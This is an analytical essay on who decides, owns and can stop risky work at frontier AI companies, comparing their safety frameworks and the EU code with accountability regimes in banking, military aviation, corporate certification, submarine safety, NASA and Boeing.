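Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. A report on all the models can include risks that a review of a single release would miss. But it is less closely tied to the decision to release a particular model, although Anthropic provides for extra updates on individual models between reports.

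Version 3.2, from April, lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers management chooses. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises the trust's E, because the trust no longer has to rely entirely on what management tells it. Version 3.2 doesn't let the trust stop a release, except through the directors it elects.

Anthropic added a sentence earlier that month saying it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. The company already had that freedom, but stating it could help a manager who proposes a pause and is told the rules don't require one.

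Anthropic put version 3.4 of its policy into effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Most were small revisions, and the company keeps the old versions online, half of them with the changes marked, so an investigator can find out which rules applied on a given day. A new employee may have more trouble knowing the current rules. If she learned the policy in March from a colleague who knew the 2025 version, both of them could be wrong by July about what it requires.

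### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit, gives release decisions to committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff must write a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level. The model can be made generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the case adequate. Google has several internal councils that could do this, including one devoted to the safety of highly advanced AI. The 2025 version also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework is clearer than most about what must exist before a release, but it is less clear about who is accountable, because an outsider can't tell which council decided or who was on it.

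Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, tied decisions to levels of risk. The company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and hold back a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk. It could release a model with moderate risk. A central review process was to involve senior decision-makers throughout, but Meta didn't name their posts. The rule on when to stop is strict, but its effect depends on who classifies the risk, because work stops if the risk is rated "critical" and can continue if it is rated "high".

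xAI said in its 2025 Risk Management Framework that it intended to designate a risk owner for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It was much less specific about who approves a release. A risk owner who can't delay one has accountability without authority.

The table sets out the main written decision rights. Where a company's text is silent, somebody still makes the decision.

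| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: start a training run | No general role for the Safety Advisory Group | Presumably leadership | Board | Nothing required by the framework |
| OpenAI: release a model under the framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | For major releases, test results and reasons, with redactions |
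| OpenAI: change the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | The new text |
| Anthropic: release a model (version 2.2, 2025) | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board, through its general powers | Key information on tests and safeguards |
| Anthropic: choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report (since April 2026) | Management proposes | Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | Not specified | The Risk Report |
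| Google DeepMind: release a model at a critical capability level (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | Model cards |
| Meta: release a frontier model (2025) | Reviewers from several disciplines | Senior decision-makers | Not specified | Varies by model |
| xAI: release a frontier model (2025) | Risk owners, where appointed | Not clearly assigned | Not specified | Model cards |

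The written rules are most detailed for public release, when outsiders are watching, and least detailed for the start of training. This is understandable because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a decision to train can be hard to reverse because of the contracts for computing power that support it.

### What the European code requires

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

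Measure 8.1 of the chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It divides the work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it covers | Who should hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
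| Ownership | Managing the risks, including their assessment and reduction and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, with parts assigned to the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking that work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research, product development or another core activity that may create the risk |
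| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A designated party, such as the head of internal audit, with the support of an audit function and, where appropriate, outsiders |

Companies must divide these responsibilities among the board, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers. A company that follows everything in the last column, as far as is appropriate to its risks, can presume that it complies, but it may also comply in another way that suits its structure. Smaller companies have lighter duties, such as giving oversight to a single director.

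The head of research is a sensible owner of a model's risks because she can change how her staff train it. She also wants the model to succeed, so the code assigns somebody else to check her. Banks similarly use the three lines model, which separates the people who run the business, those who support and monitor them, and internal audit.

Even with this separation, the monitoring executive can still report to the chief executive, who may want the launch more than anyone. The measure also doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. If she assessed a model as too dangerous and the chief executive released it anyway, the company would still have allocated its responsibilities in line with the measure.

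### How the companies' texts compare

OpenAI clearly assigns oversight to the Safety and Security Committee at group level and to the Irish board for EU purposes, but its governance framework doesn't identify an executive who owns any of its four types of risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, which in effect makes him the owner, but he can delegate the decision to anyone.

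OpenAI's public documents don't identify a monitoring executive either. The governance framework lists a chief compliance officer and a chief information security officer among the people who can propose changes to it, and either could probably do the monitoring without running research. The framework also describes legal reviews and outside security audits, but doesn't designate anyone to give the board assurance about the whole process.

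None of this shows that OpenAI is breaking the code. OpenAI describes its governance framework as a public summary of a fuller document, which may well contain the missing names. Regulators can ask for that document, but employees and the public have only the summary and can't tell from it who is responsible for a risk such as loss of control.

Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk, and the trust's new powers over outside review are closer to the code's idea of assurance than anything in OpenAI's public texts. The Responsible Scaling Officer fits the code less clearly. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the code, an executive who leads research can own a risk but can't monitor it if the company relies on the safe harbour. With such an executive as the officer, Anthropic would need a second one to do the monitoring.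 The officer jointly approved releases under the 2025 policy, which is closer to owning a risk than to monitoring it.

Google's councils could count as oversight if their members are independent enough. A council of executives with models to launch would be a poor substitute for a board committee. xAI's risk owners match the code's idea of ownership if they also run, or can change, the work that creates the risk.

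A company could meet Measure 8.1 and still let authority gradually pass to lower levels as it grows. The measure requires named responsibilities. A separate measure in the same chapter requires enough people, money and information to carry them out, but this is harder to check than whether responsibilities have been named. A monitoring executive with five staff and forty models to assess will mostly approve what the research teams send her.

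### Central and embedded risk teams

Companies also have to decide whether to put safety staff in a central team or inside the research and product teams. OpenAI moved towards embedding them in July and August 2026, when it joined its safety work to research. It also reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, the group most closely associated with testing models for severe risks, though OpenAI disputes this. Amelia Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, is one sign of the new arrangement. In August she said that training runs couldn't proceed until they met the new safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

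The main argument for embedding safety staff in research teams is that they learn more and can act earlier. A tester who sits with the researchers hears about an odd result the day it appears and can suggest a fix before the model is finished. A central team may first see the model three weeks before launch. It has formal authority to object, but it knows less than the people it is supposed to check, and a finding that the model needs more training is unwelcome that late.

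Aghion and Tirole's model also supports this argument. A subordinate has reason to keep information from a superior who might use it to overrule him. Telling her helps him only if β, the share of his best outcome he would get from her favourite project, is greater than e, his chance of being informed himself. Researchers therefore have a motive to tell a central safety team as little as they can if it can block a release and its goals are very different from theirs. They may talk more freely to a colleague who shares their deadline and can't block anything.

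That shared deadline is also the main argument for a central team. The manager who decides an embedded tester's pay and promotion may also be responsible for launching the model she tests. Even an honest tester can be affected, and after a year in the team she may have come to accept its explanations for odd results, much as NASA's engineers came to accept eroded O-rings. A central team can also hold different products to the same standard, and it sees when three teams have each dismissed the same small problem.

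Glaese's statement shows that an executive with both jobs can hold research back. She may do it more effectively than a separate head of safety could, because researchers have to take orders from her. But one person now makes the trade-off between speed and safety. If she decides that a test can wait, there may be no disagreement between departments for the chief executive to hear about. Under Measure 8.1, such an executive could own the risk but couldn't be the independent monitor if she runs research.

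What happened to the duties of OpenAI's Preparedness team matters more than whether the company broke up the team or reorganised it. The Nimrod inquiry found that harm can follow when an organisation abolishes posts faster than it reassigns their work. In May OpenAI's governance framework still listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes. Someone at the company should now be able to say who holds that right, who runs the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and who tells the Safety Advisory Group when a result looks wrong.

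A company can use different designs for different roles. It makes sense to embed the people who find and fix problems, who need to be close to the work, and to put the people who judge whether the fixes are good enough in a separate team with a different boss. The embedded testers should also be able to send their findings straight to that team. If their research manager edits the findings first, the separate team will judge only what the manager chose to pass on.

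## Making one named person answerable

A company can document who has the right to make each decision and still have nobody who answers when one goes wrong, because a committee approved it or several executives shared responsibility for it. One remedy is to give every important decision or risk a single named owner. The owner has to make sure the work gets done and answer for the result, but doesn't have to do all the work personally.

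### What an owner needs

Suppose the company with the chemistry filter makes the product manager answerable for the filter. He needs a written scope, because "filter quality" could mean pharmacists' complaints or dangerous answers, and he will naturally attend to whichever he hears about most. He also needs the authority to refuse when the sales department wants a looser setting. Finally, he needs enough staff. To have a good chance of noticing that the filter's miss rate had doubled from its usual 1%, he would have to check about a thousand dangerous requests. With one part-time reviewer he probably won't check that many, however conscientious he is.

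The owner must also face a consequence for neglecting the job, but it is hard to decide what counts as neglect. If a company dismisses the owner of a chemistry filter whenever the filter fails, he has reason to block every mention of chemistry or to hope that nobody reports the failures. If he only has to mean well, making him the owner adds little. Many schemes therefore require the owner to take reasonable steps, meaning those that a competent person in the same post would have taken with the information available at the time.

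Psychological research gives this standard some support. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain to a well-informed person, whose views they don't know, how they reached a decision. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did.

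Naming an owner can also make everyone else less careful. The reviewer who finds four bad answers may decide that the filter is the product manager's problem and not tell him about them, even though the company still needs her to.

### Apple and Amazon

According to Adam Lashinsky's book *Inside Apple* (2012), Apple listed a "directly responsible individual" beside each action item from a meeting. Naming someone takes a minute and makes clear whom to ask, but it doesn't give that person any new staff or authority.

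Amazon's "single-threaded leader" works on only one project, ideally with a team that doesn't have to wait for other teams. In *Working Backwards* (2021), the former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr describe how a plan to store and ship goods for outside sellers made little progress for more than a year while managers handled it alongside their other work. It progressed quickly after a vice-president, Tom Taylor, dropped his other responsibilities to lead it.

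Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar projects with and without such an owner. The evidence is mostly anecdotes from successful companies, some told by people who worked there. These anecdotes are about launching products, and a leader with one product and no other duties may well launch it too early. An AI company could instead appoint a single-threaded leader for a risk, such as theft of its models, but the anecdotes are little evidence of how well that would work.

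### The British regime, step by step

British banks have worked under a much more formal version since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. In 2013, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

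A bank first matches its top people to a list of senior management functions, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. Some duties come with the post. The chief operations function, for example, covers internal operations and technology. The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, including the firm's culture, whistleblowing and outsourcing, and the bank must assign each one to a senior manager.

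Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she answers for. The bank combines this information in a management responsibilities map. A duty that nobody holds is easier to spot on the map than in twenty separate job descriptions.

A regulator then has to approve each senior manager as fit and proper. Below them is a larger group of staff whose work could do significant harm, and the bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Nearly all staff have to follow basic conduct rules. Senior managers have extra duties. For example, they must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and to delegate properly.

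Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator has to prove all three. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016 before any regulator had used it.

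The regulators have also had to decide how to judge people who are new to a post. Since April 2026, someone temporarily covering a vacancy has had to follow the senior managers' conduct rules. One firm objected that it was unreasonable to judge a stand-in by the same standard as a permanent appointee. The PRA replied in *PS12/26* (2026) that it already considers how long a person had been in the post and how quickly they could have acted. An AI company would need a similar rule, since many of its managers are new to their posts.

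### What the evaluation found

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour. Firms cited better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for the board, among other examples. But the respondents were telling their regulator that its rules worked, and the PRA itself advised some caution. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of some 1,500 firms. The sample size is a smaller concern, because 120 representative firms would be enough for a reasonable estimate.

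A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board is more persuasive. The share who believed their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, though, so something else could have caused the rise.

Firms' disciplinary records are less encouraging. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, across about 7,850 senior posts. Either senior managers hardly ever break the rules or firms seldom record it when they do. Firms also cut bonuses over nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the data don't show that the regime made such cuts larger or more common.

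The most convincing benefit is that the regime helps supervisors with routine follow-up. After important meetings, the PRA's supervisors increasingly write to a firm asking which senior manager will deal with each major risk. About 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A chief executive who keeps a map of who is responsible for what could use it in the same way, by asking one person what they have done about a risk since last month.

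### Few cases, and the fine at TSB

Regulators have rarely penalised anyone under the regime. By late 2020 the PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals, but most of the cases that had finished fell under older standards. The FCA had 34 investigations and one successful action in nearly five years, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. In the best-known early case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter.

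The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but that doesn't necessarily lead to many penalties. According to more recent FCA figures, reported by the trade site AML Intelligence, cases opened solely against individuals make up less than 1% of new matters. The small share could mean that the threat of a penalty works or that managers have little to fear, and we can't tell which from the number of cases alone.

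TSB, a British bank, is the clearest example of how one named person can be held answerable after a failure. In April 2018 its move to a new computer system failed, leaving many of its 5.2 million customers unable to use banking services, according to The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown*. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's compliance with outsourcing rules and its relationship with the supplier. He did not ensure that TSB had obtained enough assurance from the supplier before going ahead, according to City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. He still gave the bank's board an assurance that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said he should not have given in that way.

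The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), issued five years after the failure, fined Abarca £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600, but it was reduced by 30% because he agreed to settle. Outsourcing was already his responsibility, so the investigators could ask whether he had done enough without first establishing whose job it was.

The PRA faulted Abarca for his own conduct, because he accepted too little evidence and then reassured the board. An AI executive who tells directors that a model's safeguards are ready, having only heard so from the team that built them, would be in much the same position. Some people will still see Abarca as a scapegoat, since TSB's board had approved the migration and the regulators don't appear to have fined any other executive personally, although they had fined the bank itself £48.65 million. The supplier also belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, which may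 have limited how hard he could press it.

This case left open whether a senior manager could also be liable for failings by the people below him, as the law firm Macfarlanes noted in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Such liability would give managers a stronger reason to find out what their staff are doing. It would also penalise some who had no realistic way of knowing, unless the regulator applied the reasonable-steps test carefully.

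### What Britain is changing

In July 2025 the government and regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms said the yearly certificates required thousands of individual assessments, and several said they had become a formality, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). A small minority wanted to keep the certificates, saying they reinforce individual accountability below senior management.

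In October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing certification, which covers about 139,000 people below the senior managers. The FCA expects the regime's annual compliance cost of £434.5 million to fall by around 53%, and more than half of that saving, £133 million, to come from ending certification, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

The regulators would also remove nine prescribed responsibilities but keep the duty of responsibility. Firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer have to submit each revision. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), firms would notify the regulator of appointments to some posts, including head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee, instead of seeking approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door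 To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people might be appointed.

None of this is final, because the consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and many of the changes depend on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

The government wants these reforms to help growth, so they are not a neutral judgment of the regime. But they suggest that the regulators value the named senior managers more than the many certificates for staff below them. An AI company that copied the regime could reasonably begin with twenty or thirty people at the top and leave out the annual certificates.

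Companies that make one named person answerable might lose some good candidates. Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime had not hindered recruitment, but some had difficulty attracting people from information technology and digital services. In 2025 several firms told HM Treasury that the regime put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. AI companies recruit mostly from technology, and often in America, so this objection matters more for them than for banks. But a candidate who refuses a post because it comes with real accountability may not be right for it.

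### Duty holders in military aviation

After the Nimrod inquiry, the armed forces introduced a chain of duty holders at three levels. A delivery duty holder, often a station or force commander, answers for day-to-day flying. An operating duty holder, a more senior commander, is the next level up, and a senior duty holder, normally the head of the service, is at the top. Military regulations make all three legally accountable for airworthiness and safe operation in their areas. They must reduce the risk to life until it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

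A duty holder who can't do this with the people and money available has to refer the risk to the level above, where someone can provide more resources or stop the flying. This is a sensible answer to the problem of accountability without authority, because the risk moves up until it reaches someone who can deal with it.

The arrangement has had some effect. In April 2014 the RAF stopped flying its air cadet gliders because of concerns about their airworthiness, and most cadets went without gliding for years.

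The duty holder system also has limits. In July 2012 two RAF Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three people. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system as a contributory factor. The Ministry of Defence had put off fitting one for years. Duty holders could identify the danger of a collision, but decisions about major equipment also depended on people outside their chain. The Defence Safety Authority, which now includes the military aviation regulator, has since repeatedly warned about shortages of qualified staff. We can't tell how many lives the duty holders have saved, because fatal accidents are too rare and flying has changed too much since the war in Afghanistan.

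### Signing for the company

American law relies more on signed certifications. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls behind it, and confirm that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

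No chief executive can check all the accounts, so many companies use sub-certifications, which the Act doesn't require. The head of a sales region signs for its figures, then a division head relies on several such statements when signing, and so on up to the top. Sub-certifications are useful when they make people check figures they would otherwise have passed on, but a poor one protects the person above, who can say that everybody below had signed. If each of the roughly 910 managers in a company of 5,300 signed every quarter, the company would collect more than 3,600 signatures a year, most of which probably nobody would read.

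The first big prosecution showed how hard it can be to prove what a signatory knew. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, stood trial for a huge accounting fraud. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

Evidence on whether signatures change conduct is mixed. In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the heads of some 950 large companies to certify their accounts under oath by a fixed date. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that investors reacted no differently to companies that certified on time and those that didn't. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Both studies measured investors' beliefs,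 which may not match what executives did.

In a 2008 study, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys looked more directly at conduct by comparing company accounts from before and after the Act. Afterwards, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to make their profits look better, but they did more to raise profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act changed many things besides signatures, so we can't attribute either change to the signatures. But the pattern suggests that managers may shift to methods the rules don't cover.

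A once-famous 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, partly on the evidence of mileage figures given to a car insurer. A larger study in 2020 found no effect, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated. Neither paper addressed the more useful question of whether executives check more when they have to sign.

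In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the same idea to privacy. It had accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier privacy order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. Under the new order, Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that its privacy programme complies. They must also certify once a year that the company complies with the order as a whole. A false certificate can bring civil or criminal penalties for the person who signs it, which makes it harder for a chief executive to disclaim responsibility for privacy.

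Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it gave Facebook's executives broad immunity for what they had already done. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order, and Meta disputed the allegation. The order has the right person signing the certificates, but the FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case against Zuckerberg over them, so the consequences of signing a false one are still untested.

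### AI laws and companies' own rules

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose duties and fines on the company, and neither makes a particular executive personally answerable for a frontier model. Signatories to the EU code are expected to assign responsibility for risks to named executives, but the company decides any consequences for those executives.

Some broader laws apply to individuals. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its replies to Ofcom's information requests. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as giving a false reply. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities fine the people directly responsible for some breaches. Neither law specifies who is answerable for starting a training run.

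AI companies' documents mostly assign decisions to posts. OpenAI's framework assigns them to the chief executive or someone he designates, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a useful start, because the board can question whoever holds the post. But the published frameworks don't specify what happens to a holder who fails to take reasonable steps. They also don't give the public anything like a responsibilities map, which might reveal responsibilities that neither of two executives holds.

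SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance with their safety rules. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 contained a similar requirement. Neither went as far as the British duty of responsibility, which lets the regulator penalise the individual.

A full version for AI companies would prescribe the responsibilities that must have an owner, including internal deployment, and each owner would need enough staff and information to take reasonable steps. Britain's financial regulators are already finding this difficult with AI. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the Mills Review, an FCA-backed study of AI in retail finance, warned in July 2026 that when a system acts within set limits under human monitoring, it may be clear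 who is accountable but hard for that person to show meaningful control. The review called for more guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in such cases.

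## Who can stop work, and how independent they are

A manager responsible for a model's safety is often also responsible for launching it on time, which gives her good reasons not to use her power to stop the work. Industries with dangerous technology have therefore often given a separate person or team the authority to stop a project, even if its manager disagrees.

### What a stop authority needs

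Suppose a month's pause in a training run would cost $100 million, and a serious security failure would do $10 billion of damage. A pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the failure. The manager of the run promised a date, so she feels the whole cost of the delay. She feels perhaps only a tenth of the cost of the failure, because others would share the blame, so she will pause only if the chance is above 10%. A safety official who gets no credit for launches has the opposite bias. If he counts only a tenth of the cost of delay, he will pause whenever the chance is above 0.1%.

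The official needs to know the work well, which usually means having his own engineers, who see the test data before anyone summarises it. His budget, pay and promotion have to come from outside the project, or its manager can punish him for stopping it. The company also has to define in advance which events trigger a stop, such as an unexplained connection to the internet, so that he doesn't have to argue at the time about whether the event is serious. Defining them also restrains him from stopping work too readily. The company needs a rule on who may restart the work and on what evidence, because the official can only cause a short delay if the project manager can restart it the next morning.

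### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, probably comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Navy created it after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks couldn't bring the submarine up.

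The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard examined 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test and found that 14% were below standard. At that rate, there could have been more than 400 bad joints on board. But Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the yard was doing these tests only where they wouldn't delay the ship.

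SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. A programme manager runs a class of submarines and is responsible for its cost, schedule and quality. Engineers who hold technical authority set the standards and decide which designs and repairs are acceptable. The programme manager may pick the cheapest acceptable option but can't approve an unacceptable one. A safety and quality assurance office checks that everyone has followed the rules, and a submarine can't start sea trials until the yard has dealt with the office's findings.

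To certify a submarine, the Navy requires objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact that someone else can verify, based on an observation, measurement or test. Experience and confidence don't count. The Navy audits each submarine before certifying it, and separately audits the shipyards and offices that do the work. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes that the auditors expect to find mistakes and treat them as lessons. Yearly staff training includes the story of Thresher, so newcomers learn why the rules exist.

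A procedure called re-entry control also sets rules for restarting. A shipyard that opens a certified system for repairs must record the work and produce new evidence before the certification is valid again. If the shipyard doesn't produce that evidence, the Navy can limit how deep the submarine may dive.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Comparing these records exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier one includes primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost about one submarine every six years, counting Thresher. Even at that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Better navigation and training must explain part of the improvement, but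 SUBSAFE very likely made a substantial difference too.

The programme covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. It doesn't cover other dangers such as arson, and a fire set by a shipyard worker ruined USS Miami in dry dock in 2012. Its evidence is also only as reliable as the people who produce it. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines from 1985 to 2017.

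AI companies can't simply copy this. A class of submarines takes many years to design, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. Engineers can calculate the pressure on a hull at any depth and test whether a weld will hold, but nobody can similarly calculate whether a model will behave well in a situation its developers didn't foresee. The Navy also has no competitor that will sell a submarine first. A company could, however, start with an equally narrow programme, limited to preventing the theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ensuring that it can shut a model down. Both are closer to ordinary engineering than judging a model's character.

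### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia held up SUBSAFE as an example for NASA. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards and have the sole right to waive them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

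NASA initially gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it in particular fields. Under Michael Griffin, administrator from 2005, the agency spread it among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them at its field centres. These officials work alongside a project but don't report to its manager. If they disagree with the manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as the administrator if necessary.

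The arrangement soon faced a serious test. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some foam ramps on its fuel tank. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, though that doesn't show Griffin was right. Unlike the official who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin had heard the objections, and everyone knew he had accepted the risk.

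Reviewers were less confident that NASA had changed. Seven members of an outside group that assessed its return to flight complained in 2005 that launch dates were still driving the engineering. That year, Leveson and colleagues simulated the new technical authority for NASA, and it sustained itself in some runs but gradually lost influence in others. In its report for 2014, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, was still asking for ad hoc risk management to be replaced by formal processes with clear accountability. NASA's system seems good at getting an objection to the top, but it gives the objector much less power to stop a launch than the investigation board had wanted.

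### Boeing's representatives of the regulator

Many of the people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX for the government worked for Boeing. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers and deal with them directly, but from 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing chose which employees would act for the FAA. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

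A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put the programme under heavy cost and schedule pressure, and that Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives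 who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so moving all the work into the regulator wouldn't have been enough. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate. American airlines had an excellent safety record under it, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could.

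They had the knowledge that a stop authority needs, but their pay and careers depended on the company they were supposed to stop. In December 2020, Congress dealt with part of this by requiring the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose and prohibiting undue pressure on them. It also ordered an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The panel, which interviewed more than 250 people, found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the representatives' management, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

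### Whether good organisation is enough

SUBSAFE's record suggests that a well-designed organisation can make a dangerous technology very safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this was true of every technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee, and which are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Staff on the spot need to use their own judgement to deal with complex interactions, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought that an organisation couldn't have both.

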